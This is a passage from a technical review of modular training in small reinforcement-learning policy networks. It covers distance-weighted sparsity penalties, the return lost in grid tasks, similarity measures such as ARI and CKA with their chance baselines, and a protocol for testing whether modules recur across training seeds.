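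At the chosen setting of 0.95, both scores rose with the strength of the penalty. Between $\lambda_{cc} = 0.01$ and 0.15, mean isolation increased from 0.78 to 0.95 and mean correlation alignment from 0.24 to 0.83, over ten seeds in each of three environments. These figures come from the extended Louvain algorithm, whose merging step favours high alignment. Alignment also rose under the standard algorithm, from 0.17 to 0.38, so the merging step raises the scores but is not the source of the trend.

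The absolute scores deserve more caution. Soligo and colleagues chose the logarithm, $d_s$, the pruning threshold and the schedule partly because they gave good isolation and alignment, and the same settings might well do worse on a new task.

### What modules cost in return

At the penalty strength where modules emerge, the agents lose some return, and the amount depends on the environment.

| Environment | Fall in return |
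|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.4% |
| Dynamic Obstacles in three dimensions | 12.5% |
| Go to Key | 0.8% |

In exchange, the number of parameters falls by about 90%. In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent has to reach a goal while three balls each take a random step every time it takes one, and a collision ends the episode without reward. Whether the square to the right is safe depends on both the horizontal and the vertical distance to each ball. The penalty discourages the very weights that bring vertical information into the horizontal module, which probably explains part of the loss. In Go to Key, the agent also has to avoid something, but only a single wrong key that doesn't move. When Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty beyond the point where modules separate, the networks relied more and more on the position of the goal until they used no other input, and eventually the return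 collapsed.

The earlier version of the study reported a larger drop in returns in Dynamic Obstacles. Returns fell by 13.7% when modules first appeared in some runs, and by 20.6% on average at the penalty strength where they appeared in all ten runs. That version used L1 instead of the logarithm, 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 32, and no fine-tuning after pruning, so the later improvement can't be attributed to any one change. The earlier version also included agents with a plain L1 penalty, and their returns fell in much the same way as the penalty grew. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from having few weights rather than from arranging them in modules.

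The loss in performance can also be close to zero. On a version of the video game Pong with six numbers as input, penalised agents still achieved a perfect score, one of them with 37 parameters instead of 435. The paddle in Pong moves along a single axis, and the network formed a single module, so the penalty evidently doesn't split a policy in two on every task.

### Where the method comes from

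Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, combined the distance-weighted penalty with neuron swaps and called the result brain-inspired modular training. Biologists had already proposed that brains are modular because long connections use energy and space, and earlier researchers had evolved tiny artificial networks under a similar penalty. Liu and colleagues instead used gradient descent, the standard training method. They conjectured that ordinary networks lack the modularity of brains because neither the training objective nor the usual penalties depend on a neuron's position in its layer.

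One of their experiments closely resembles steering along two axes. A network received four numbers and had to compute two outputs, $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, which share no inputs. The network split into two parallel parts, one for each output, and its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other formulas the error grew about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very small values, and accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

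On another regression task, an L1 penalty alone produced a sparse network but not a modular one. Adding either distance weighting or swaps made the network easier to interpret, and adding both worked best, judging by eye. By scoring the same comparison, Soligo and colleagues found that the two additions have different effects.

A penalty on connections can also produce structural modules that don't have separate functions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module contributed to the same answer, somewhat like a vote.

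In *Growing Brains*, Liu et al. applied the method to recurrent networks that learned a set of related tasks. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to each other, so position and function became organised at the same time.

### Modules from sparsity or competition alone

Two studies from 2026 obtained specialised parts without using distances. In the October study, *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five arithmetic rules at once, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a^2$. They added only a penalty on the size of the weights. After training, they silenced each weight separately, measured how much each rule's output changed, and kept only the most important weights for one rule.

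Under an L1 penalty, these small subnetworks still computed their own rule but did worse on the others. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and preserved their rule less completely. An L2 penalty also gave larger and less selective subnetworks, as expected, since this penalty is lower when weight is spread evenly. Specialisation was strongest in the deeper layers. In the deepest layer, a score for how concentrated each weight's importance was on particular rules had a median of 0.88 under a fairly strong L1 penalty and 0.28 without one, over 30 runs each. The first layer remained largely shared. The earlier grid study has a similar pattern, with shared features in the first layer of weights and separate second and third layers.

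Sparsity alone can therefore produce specialised parts, which agrees with the large effect of any weight penalty in the grid. But these parts are sets of weights that can overlap, rather than separate groups of neurons, so Shi and colleagues measured a weaker property than isolation. Their network also had a separate block of outputs for each rule, which labelled the parts of the task. A policy network has no such labels, though its separate actions for each axis play a somewhat similar role.

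The August study, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026), trained an image classifier with one layer divided into four competing blocks. For each image, only the block with the strongest activation stays on. An additional training objective encourages a clear winner for each image and spreads wins evenly among the blocks, without using the image's class. Accuracy on 100 classes was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. The winning block also became informative about the class, with a mutual information of 0.65 out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 for the strongest block in an ordinary network.

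Rossigneux and Haroun also tested a penalty that concentrates weights within predefined groups. It gave a mutual information of only 0.05, so grouping the weights did not make the groups specialise by class. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the grid results. The grid penalty lets groups form wherever the task allows, whereas this one fixes their membership in advance. The grid task also has separate input features and actions for each axis, which have no obvious counterpart in image classes.

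The interventions give less clear evidence in favour of competition. In the network with competition, silencing a block in one layer reduced accuracy on its preferred classes by 11.0 percentage points more than on other classes, compared with 10.6 points in the ordinary network. In the next layer the differences were 18.2 and 6.8 points, so competition did have an effect there. When all blocks stayed on during training, they still came to prefer particular classes, but accuracy fell when Rossigneux and Haroun then switched off all but the winning block, so blocks learned to work without the others only when training required it.

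### What induced modules reveal about ordinary training

An induced module shows that a policy divided this way can do the task and that gradient descent can find such a policy. In Go to Key, the agent loses less than 1% of its return, so a policy that steers by separate axes can perform nearly as well as one trained with ordinary PPO. The loss is larger in Dynamic Obstacles, which suggests that ordinary policies do something useful there that the divided ones no longer do.

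Ordinary policies may not be divided in the same way, because their weights are much less concentrated. In the earlier version of the study, Soligo and colleagues could delete 85% of a penalised agent's parameters without reducing its mean return, but only about 10% of an ordinary agent's. This rules out a clean division of the weights in those ordinary agents. The same functions may still exist there in a more tangled form, but only studies of agents trained without the penalty can settle that.

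The way the task is encoded also affects which modules appear. The grid agents' inputs and actions are already separated by axis, so a division by axis incurs the smallest penalty, and training favours it. An agent that saw the same grid as an image would have to compute the horizontal and vertical distances first, and a different division might then incur the smallest penalty. If penalised agents with different seeds all divide by axis, much of the agreement could come from the encoding and the penalty they share.

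Because the penalty starts late, a researcher could test whether it creates the division between modules or exposes one that ordinary training had already made. The researcher could save the policy at 20% of training, let the run continue, and note which neurons end up in the horizontal and vertical modules. Swaps change a neuron's position but not its identity, so the researcher could then silence the same neurons in the saved policy. If silencing each group impaired only its own kind of steering, the division would have existed before the penalty. If both kinds of steering suffered equally, the penalty would have created the division, at least at the level of neurons.

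## When two runs have the same module

Suppose we train two agents with different seeds and find two modules in each. We can compare these modules in four ways, from weak to strong:

1. Degree: the two networks are modular to a similar extent.
2. Connections: their modules contain the same input features and actions.
3. Representation: their modules respond alike to the same observations.
4. Intervention: silencing or altering matching modules changes behaviour alike.

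Two runs can pass one test and fail the next, as in this invented example. An agent moves around a grid with walls. For each of the four directions, it observes how far the target lies in that direction (zero if it lies the other way) and whether a wall blocks the next square. This gives it eight inputs, and it has four actions.

One run might put right and left in one module and up and down in the other, while another run pairs right with up and left with down. Both agents can reach the target because each action mostly needs the two inputs for its own direction. Both networks can also have an isolation of 0.9, in which case the two runs pass the degree test but fail the connections test. Likewise, the high isolation that Soligo and colleagues measured at a strong penalty is evidence only about degree.

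Two runs can also divide by axis, with the same inputs and actions in each module, and still fail the representation test. The horizontal module might respond mainly to the target's distance in one run and mainly to walls in the other. If the positions of walls and targets are independent, the two modules' activations have almost nothing in common.

Agents A and B from the earlier comparison of three invented agents pass the representation test perfectly, because they differ only in whether horizontal or vertical steering has more influence. For a target two squares right and two up, silencing the horizontal neuron changes A's first move from right to up but doesn't change B's, because B was already going up. The two agents therefore fail the intervention test if we compare first moves. They pass if we compare the skill each loses over a whole episode, because both can still reach the target's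 row but can no longer steer toward its column. Since the result depends on how behaviour is measured, researchers should choose the measure before they intervene.

"Weak to strong" describes this order only loosely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The intervention test isn't stronger than the representation test by this definition, because two modules can pass it and still represent the target differently. For example, one module's activations might grow with the target's distance, while another's switch on whenever the target lies to the right. Silencing either module would remove steering to the right, even though they represent distance differently. The intervention test comes last because it bears most directly on what a module does.

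### Inputs and actions as shared labels

Inputs and actions have the same labels in every run, but hidden neurons do not. For example, "distance to the target on the right" is the same input whichever hidden neurons use it. We can therefore restrict each run's partition to its inputs and actions and compare the two partitions with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), the chance-corrected agreement score introduced earlier.

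The invented agent has 12 labelled nodes. Run A splits them six and six by axis, with four inputs and two actions in each module. Run B does the same, except that the sensor for a wall above the agent is in the horizontal module, so its modules have seven and five nodes. Run A places 30 pairs of nodes together, run B places 31 together, and 25 pairs are together in both. There are 66 pairs in all, so we would expect $30\times31/66 \approx 14.1$ shared pairs by chance. This gives

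$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{25-14.1}{30.5-14.1} \approx 0.66$$

where 30.5 is the average of 30 and 31. Other differences from run A give the following scores.

| Difference from run A | ARI |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One input in the wrong module | 0.66 |
| Two inputs from the same module in the wrong one | 0.40 |
| One input from each module swapped | 0.39 |
| Right grouped with up, left with down | −0.10 |

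With so few nodes, a single node has a large effect on the score, but 0.66 is still hard to reach by chance. Of the 792 ways to choose five of the 12 nodes as the smaller module, only 12 (1.5%) agree this well with run A.

A misplaced node isn't necessarily a mistake. If a wall blocks the way up, the agent has to go sideways, so a horizontal module could make good use of that sensor. The ARI would also fall to 0.66 if the misplaced node were the action "up", but that would change what the module controls. Researchers should therefore report which nodes moved, along with the score.

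Shared inputs can also distort the score. If both modules use an input about equally, a tiny difference in weights determines which module it is assigned to, so two nearly identical networks can score 0.66. If all the inputs disconnected by pruning are put in one "unused" module, two networks would count as agreeing about modules when they agree only about which inputs to ignore.

### Matching neurons by their activations

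To compare the hidden neurons, we can run both networks on the same observations and look for neurons that respond alike. If $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in one network and $y_j$ that of neuron $j$ in the other, their correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged, so the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks does no harm here. Pairing neurons by correlation also deals with their arbitrary order.

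One can pair each neuron with the neuron it correlates with most, even if several neurons share a partner, or use the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Suppose neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with neuron $a$ and 0.90 with neuron $b$, while neuron 2 has 0.90 with $a$ and 0.10 with $b$. The first method pairs both neurons with $a$. The second pairs 1 with $b$ and 2 with $a$, for a total of 1.80. A greedy one-to-one search starts with the highest correlation, so it pairs 1 with $a$, which leaves 2 with $b$ and gives a total of 1.05.

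*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used both kinds of pairing on four image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights and had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close match. Seven of the eight best pairs in that layer stayed the same when similarity was measured by mutual information instead of correlation.

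For most neurons, the best partner was also the one-to-one partner, but where the two differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may spread the same information over different numbers of neurons. If one network represents faces with six neurons and another with five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same small set of directions, even though the individual neurons differed. A module can therefore have a counterpart in another run even when its individual neurons have none.

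Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Agent Embeddings*, adapted this method to reinforcement learning policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. Each policy had one hidden layer of 30 neurons, and the researchers compared activations on 10,000 states. They found that good agents had similar representations but made different decisions, while bad agents had dissimilar representations but made similar decisions. At least for whole networks, policies can therefore have similar representations without behaving similarly, and vice versa.

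However, Chang and colleagues sampled the ten good networks in this comparison from a generative model that had learned from the weights of trained policies, rather than training each network separately. This may have made the networks' neurons more alike. Their measure of distance is also lenient. It is the difference between the total correlation when each neuron is paired with its best partner and the total when the pairing must be one-to-one. This difference is zero whenever no two neurons share a best partner, even if every correlation is low.

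### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two groups of neurons without pairing individual neurons, and the groups can differ in size. Let $A$ be a table with one row for each neuron in a module of the first run and one column for each observation, and let $B$ be the same kind of table for a module of the second run. Column 5 must refer to the same observation in both tables. After we subtract each neuron's mean activation from its row, the linear version is

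$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, each entry of $AB^{\top}$ is the covariance between a neuron in one module and a neuron in the other. The numerator is therefore large if the two modules vary together, and the denominator corrects for how much each varies by itself. CKA is 0 if every neuron in one module is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. It is 1 if the two modules' activations are the same up to a rotation and a common change of scale.

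For two single neurons, CKA is the squared correlation between their activations. When the target is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares to the agent's right, a neuron that tracks the distance has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and one that tracks only whether the target is to the right has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their CKA is 0.6, although either neuron can steer the agent to the right.

CKA doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, but it does depend on their individual scales. Suppose two runs have the same module of two ReLU neurons, whose activations are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The CKA is 1. Now multiply the activations of the first neuron by 10 in one run and those of the second neuron by 10 in the other run, and divide their outgoing weights by 10 to compensate. Both policies behave exactly as before, but the CKA falls to 0.02. Giving every neuron the same variance before comparing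 prevents this, but a neuron that hardly responds to anything then counts as much as the rest.

CKA can also overstate how similar two modules are. Suppose two modules share a signal with a variance of 100 that has no effect on the agent's actions. Each module also has a signal with a variance of 1 that steers the agent, and these two steering signals are unrelated. The CKA is still 0.9999.

### How well similarity scores track differences between seeds

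*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examined whether such scores respond to important changes but not to unimportant ones. It compared CKA with two alternatives. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds weighted combinations of neurons that correlate across two networks. The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation.

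The first test compared language models that differed only in their seed, on the assumption that the same layer should look similar across them. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Changing the seed therefore affected PWCCA distance more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better and could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10.

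They then deleted the directions in which a layer's activations varied least, and kept deleting until the damaged layer was further from the original than a layer trained with another seed. With CKA, this meant removing 97% of the directions, by which point the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With PWCCA, it meant removing about 55%, and accuracy was 75%. So CKA was less sensitive to lost information, which fits the example above, where the signal with the largest variance dominates the score.

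Ding and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. They took the most accurate model in a set as the reference, then checked whether models whose representations were further from the reference's also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| What varied, and the accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
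| Seed and layer; classifier on a language task | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted directions; classifier on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; unfamiliar sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed; corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

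The last three rows come closest to comparing separately trained policies, because the seeds there covered the whole of training. None of the scores predicted well which of those models would behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may simply have varied less among these models, leaving less to predict. They studied whole layers of language and image models, so the results may not apply to small modules in a policy. Still, a high CKA between modules in two runs is weak evidence that both would respond alike to a new situation.

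Raising CKA on purpose doesn't necessarily help either. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained networks to recognise imagined movements from recordings of brain activity, with an extra objective that rewarded high CKA between different people. Training raised CKA within each batch, but on held-out recordings a separate measure of agreement between people fell from 0.153 without the extra objective to 0.135 at its highest weight.

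Different scores can also disagree because they compare different things. Neighbour overlap, for example, is the share of an observation's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks' activations, averaged over all observations. Shi, Han and colleagues point out that changing all distances nonlinearly while preserving their order leaves the neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. Two modules can therefore have the same neighbourhoods but different geometry, so a report that calls them "similar" should name the score.

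### What a score means without a baseline

A CKA of 0.14 or 0.8 doesn't mean much until we know what unrelated modules would score. For example, in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) studied ProcGen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. Keshari compared a network's activations on 1,024 observations from training levels with its activations on 1,024 different observations from new levels. In one game, the CKA was 0.144, about six times the 0.023 that remained after shuffling one set.

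The comparison was invalid because column 5 no longer referred to the same observation in both tables, so the result is not evidence of a shared representation. Keshari repeated the comparison with 512 observations from matching time steps. Training levels scored 0.259 against new levels and 0.251 against other training levels. Shuffling one side reduced both scores to about 0.04. The score therefore depended on how far into an episode each observation came, and hardly at all on the type of level.

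The same mistake is easy to make with two training runs, since each agent collects its own observations. If we record one episode from each agent and compare the activations step by step, the modules may look similar only because both change as the episode goes on. We should instead give both networks the same list of observations. In a small grid, this list can contain every possible position. In a larger environment, it should include situations that each agent visits, because a list from only one agent might contain situations the other has never seen.

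Even with shuffled observations, CKA isn't zero. Keshari gives its exact expected value for $n$ observations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{PR_A\,PR_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $PR$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which a module's activations vary. Two modules with a participation ratio of 10 would score about 0.01 by chance on 1,000 observations, but 0.53 on 20. In the game just described, one type of network had a raw CKA 3.44 times that of another, but only 1.14 times as high when each was measured relative to its shuffled baseline.

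Neighbour overlap also has a simple chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues define it as the expected score after randomly reordering one model's inputs. With $m$ observations, each of the other $m-1$ is then equally likely to be among the $k$ neighbours, so the expected overlap is $k/(m-1)$. With ten neighbours, chance is 1% for 1,001 observations but 25% for 41. An overlap of 30% would therefore be strong evidence of similarity with 1,001 observations but almost none with 41.

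If $k$ stays at ten while the number of observations $m$ grows, the ten nearest observations lie closer together, so the score compares the networks at a finer scale. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap on larger test sets to this effect. Comparisons between environments should therefore keep $k/m$ fixed.

A baseline must also include any selection that went into the real score. If we compare every module in one run with every module in another and report the best match, the best of many unrelated pairs will be well above the average unrelated pair. Shi, Han and colleagues describe a calibration that deals with this by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled inputs. It takes a high quantile $c$ of the resulting scores and rescales the observed score $s$ to

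$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \frac{\max(s-c,\,0)}{s_{\max}-c}$$

For an observed overlap of 0.30 and a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is 0.20 if $c$ is 0.12, but only 0.03 if $c$ is 0.28. Calibration can also mislead when the score is the maximum over many pairs of layers. The chance level then grows with the number of directions in the activations, so calibration lowers some networks' scores more than others'. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85.

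A shuffled baseline is easy to exceed because shuffling removes every link between the two networks' inputs. Even untrained networks will have some similarity if they process the same observations, because random weights preserve much of the inputs' geometry. Neurons within one policy may also resemble each other regardless of module. If matched modules have a CKA of 0.80 and random groups of the same size have 0.78, the networks are alike but the modules contribute almost nothing to the similarity.

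Behavioural measures need their own baseline. In Go to Key, an episode ends at either key, so a random agent reaches the correct one about half the time. If silencing a module reduces the success rate from 98% to 50%, the agent may have lost all of its ability rather than half. Success rates can also depend on how the agent selects actions. In the ProcGen game Miner, Keshari measured an average return of 5.93 when agents sampled their actions and 0.60 when the same agents took their most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. Using different action-selection rules before and after an intervention could easily produce a large effect unrelated to the module.

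### The policy's seed and the tool's seed

Tools for finding modules can have seeds of their own. The Louvain search is partly random, and other tools are neural networks with their own initial weights. Rerunning such a tool on one trained agent and retraining the agent are different experiments, but researchers could describe either as a test across seeds.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven robot-control policies using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. For two of the policies, they trained five autoencoders with different seeds on the same recorded activations. The most stable features were active at similar times in each autoencoder, and the researchers concluded that these features reflected structure in the policy rather than accidents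 of the autoencoder's seed.

The experiment supports that conclusion only for features selected for their stability, and the comparison used a single rollout. All five autoencoders analysed the same policy, so the experiment can show how much the results vary between autoencoders, but it can't establish whether a retrained policy would have the same features.

The choice of test episodes adds a third kind of variation.

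| What the researcher repeats | What the differences reflect |
|---|---|
| The whole training of the policy | Differences between agents, plus the two below |
| The analysis of one trained policy | Instability of the tool |
| The choice of observations or episodes | Sampling error |

Keshari evaluated the same trained agents on three random selections of levels from one game. The $p$-value for a difference between two types of network ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so the selection of levels could determine whether the difference appeared significant. He treated the repeated evaluations as measurements of the same agents, not as independent evidence. Repeated module searches should be treated the same way.

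Running the tool repeatedly on one policy is still useful because it gives a ceiling for agreement. If two Louvain searches of the same network have an average ARI of 0.85, an ARI of 0.80 between two training runs is weak evidence that the networks differ. If searches of the same network always agree, 0.80 must reflect a difference between the networks.

A researcher should report agreement and its ceiling separately, because the gap between them can shrink even when agreement falls. When Notaro and colleagues rewarded CKA during training, the gap shrank by 0.057 because their estimate of the ceiling fell more than agreement did. They also attributed between 57% and 69% of the variance in their measures to the training seed. This estimate is rough, since they had only three seeds per setting, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from one or two runs.

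### A protocol for comparing runs

A study of whether modules recur could combine these tests as follows:

1. Train at least several agents with different seeds, and check that each performs well above random play.
2. Search for modules in each agent many times with the same settings. Keep the groupings that recur, and record how well the searches agree.
3. Silence each module in turn and record the effect on behaviour, using one list of observations for all agents.
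4. Pair the modules of every two agents so that paired modules have effects as similar as possible.
5. Repeat the pairing with random groups of neurons of the same size, and compare the results.

Step 3 should record how far the score for "right" moves relative to "left", and the score for "up" relative to "down". Plain changes in action probabilities can be misleading because probabilities add up to 1, so silencing a horizontal module can raise the probabilities of "up" and "down" even if vertical steering works as before. Suppose the average sizes of the changes in the two relative scores are as follows.

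| Module | Right against left | Up against down |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, module 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Run A, module 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Run B, module 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Run B, module 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Pairing modules with the same number gives a total difference of 6.3, and pairing module 1 in each run with module 2 in the other gives 0.9, so the second pairing is better. However, two modules can have the same average effect but act on different squares. A stricter comparison correlates the signed changes across observations. This would still match the horizontal neurons of agents A and B, whose effects differ in size but are always proportional. The researcher should select the pairing on one half of the observations and calculate the final agreement on the other half. The researcher can then use the ARI on inputs and actions to check whether modules with the same effect also have the same connections,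 and the CKA between paired modules to check whether they have the same representations.

The random groups in step 5 should contain as many neurons from each layer as the real modules do. In a pruned network, they should contain only neurons that are still connected, since silencing a disconnected neuron has no effect and would make the real modules look better than they are. Each random draw also needs the full search for the best pairing, because the best of many pairings can match well by chance. Two modules per run allow two complete pairings, and five allow 120. If four of 999 random draws match at least as well as the real modules, the $p$-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.

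A module could have a larger effect than a random group just because its weights are strong, so a stricter comparison uses random groups with about the same total weight as the module. Some modules may have no counterpart, so the procedure should allow a module to stay unpaired, and the study should report how often that happens. Ten agents give 45 pairs of runs, but the pairs are not independent because each agent appears in nine of them. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole agents rather than pairs.

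## Do the modules recur across seeds?

Soligo and colleagues released the first version of the grid study in January 2025 and the final version in June 2025. The final version's abstract describes the "consistent emergence" of separate modules for different axes. As evidence across seeds, the first version reports that all ten agents divided into modules once the penalty was strong enough, while the final version gives average scores over thirty agents and shows diagrams of nine networks. It is less certain that agents with different seeds divide in the same way, because the published scores never compare one agent's modules with another's.

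### Ten agents in the first version

In the first version, Soligo and colleagues trained agents on Dynamic Obstacles, the task with three moving balls, using ten seeds and a range of penalty strengths. Without the penalty, the modularity score $Q$ was 0.12, which does not indicate modules because the uniform four-layer network described earlier scores 0.17 when cut in half. Two modules began to appear at a penalty strength of 0.0004, and above 0.0014 they appeared with every seed. Networks with two visible modules had a $Q$ of about 0.4 or more.

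Between these two strengths, the seed affected whether an agent had visible modules. The last agent to divide did so at 3.5 times the penalty strength at which the first did. The result of ten out of ten therefore applies only to strong penalties, which also reduced these agents' return by about a fifth.

To see what a $Q$ of 0.4 means, suppose a network has two modules with equal total weight, and a share $x$ of all the weight crosses between them. Then $Q = 0.5 - x$, so a score of 0.4 means that 10% of the weight crosses, and each module has an isolation of 0.82. However, a sparse network can reach the same score without two functions. Suppose four inputs each lead through their own two hidden neurons to a single shared action, and all twelve weights are 1. If each pathway is a module and the action belongs to one of them, then

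$$Q = \frac{2+2+2+3}{12} - \frac{5^2+5^2+5^2+9^2}{24^2} \approx 0.48$$

This network controls only one action, so it can't contain separate modules for steering along two axes. A high $Q$ in all ten runs would not by itself show that the same two modules recurred. That conclusion depends on what the researchers saw in the networks.

### Thirty agents in the final version

The final version covers ten seeds in each of three environments, but its penalty strengths are on a different scale. At the same $\lambda_{cc}$, the first version's penalty is 29 times the final version's for a weight of 1 between two aligned neurons, but six times for a weight of 1 that spans a distance of 1.25. The smaller hidden layers also have a quarter as many weights between them. No single factor converts one scale to the other, so a strength of 0.15 in the final version can't be compared with 0.0014 in the first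 by taking their ratio.

Isolation and correlation alignment both rose with the penalty. At a strength of 0.15, mean isolation was 0.949 and mean alignment was 0.825, slightly below the alignment peak of 0.834 at a weaker penalty. Soligo and colleagues plotted the spread between seeds but gave no numbers for it, so it is hard to judge whether this small decline is meaningful.

The means limit how many runs could have gone badly, because neither score can exceed 1. With a mean isolation of 0.949, the thirty agents together fall short of perfect isolation by $30\times0.051 = 1.53$. An agent with an isolation of 0.5 or less would account for at least 0.5 of this shortfall, so there can be at most three such agents. The same calculation for alignment allows up to ten agents at 0.5 or below. The means are therefore good evidence that nearly all the agents had well-isolated modules, but a sizeable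 minority could have had modules that didn't match the activations well.

Both scores measure one network at a time, so averaging them over seeds doesn't compare the agents with each other. All thirty agents could score highly even if some paired "right" with "left" and others paired "right" with "up", as in the earlier example.

The search merges modules to raise these same scores, so it may also make the agents look more alike than they are. Even for an agent with no natural division, the search returns the best partition it can find.

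### Two structures in Go to Key

In the final version, the diagrams are the only direct evidence of which inputs and actions the modules share across seeds. Besides the main example for each environment, the appendix has diagrams for two more seeds. In both obstacle tasks, flat and three-dimensional, the networks have the same structure for all three seeds. In Go to Key, the networks have two different structures, and in one of them an action is disconnected from the rest of the network.

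A disconnected action has the same score in every situation, but the agent can still use it. The policy sets each action's probability by comparing its score with the others, so a disconnected action becomes likely when the other scores are low. Suppose "left" always has a score of 0. The horizontal module sets the score for "right" to 3 if the target is to the right and −3 otherwise, and the vertical module does the same for "up" and "down".

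| Target | Right | Up | Down | Left | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the left | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Straight to the right | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Above and to the left | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |

This agent first moves up or down to the target's row and then usually moves left if the target is on that side. It can steer in all four directions, and its two modules remain separate. Connecting "left" would only increase the penalty.

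The return in Go to Key also suggests that the real agent still uses its disconnected action. If the agent and the target start on random squares, the target lies to the left in 40% of episodes, and an agent that never moved left would fail in all of them. One such agent among ten would lower the mean return by about 4%, but the measured loss was only 0.8%. This assumes that the agent in the diagram was one of the ten averaged. If the explanation is right, any of the four actions could serve as the default, so retraining with more seeds should sometimes disconnect a different one.

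Whether the two structures count as the same modules depends on the test. In the invented agent with eight inputs and four actions, moving one action into a module of its own lowers the ARI on inputs and actions from 1 to 0.85, while putting it in the wrong module lowers the ARI to 0.66. An intervention could reveal a larger difference. If a researcher greatly lowers all the scores from the horizontal module, an agent with both horizontal actions connected stops moving sideways, but the agent in the table stops moving right and still moves left by default.

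### What the diagrams leave open

Of the four tests of sameness, the agents agree well on degree. For connections, visual inspection of three networks per environment showed full agreement in two environments and partial agreement in the third. Soligo and colleagues did not report scores for how similar matching modules from different seeds are in their representations of the same observations or in their effects on behaviour.

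Visual inspection is stronger evidence here than in an ordinary network because pruning removes many connections entirely. If a module receives only horizontal distances and connects only to "left" and "right", it can't steer vertically. If the agent also reaches its targets reliably, that module must be doing at least some of the horizontal steering. Two such agents with different seeds would have modules with the same broad job, and showing this wouldn't require a similarity score.

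The argument is weaker when modules share inputs or retain a few links to each other. In Dynamic Obstacles, for example, horizontal steering also needs vertical information about the balls. One agent's steering module might avoid any nearby ball, while another's, with the same inputs and actions, avoids only balls in the same row. The modules' diagrams could look alike even though the agents would respond differently to a ball one row away.

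Soligo and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that interpreting networks from visualisations risks being subjective, so they intervened on the modules. Such interventions can show what a module does in one agent, but not whether its counterpart in another agent does the same.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across a busy road, and always moving up earns a reward of about 21. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined Freeway agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. Two agents with different seeds had almost the same number of active neurons in the next layer and earned similar rewards, but they responded very differently when the researchers removed those neurons.

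| Agent | Active neurons | Reward | Reward without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Seed 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

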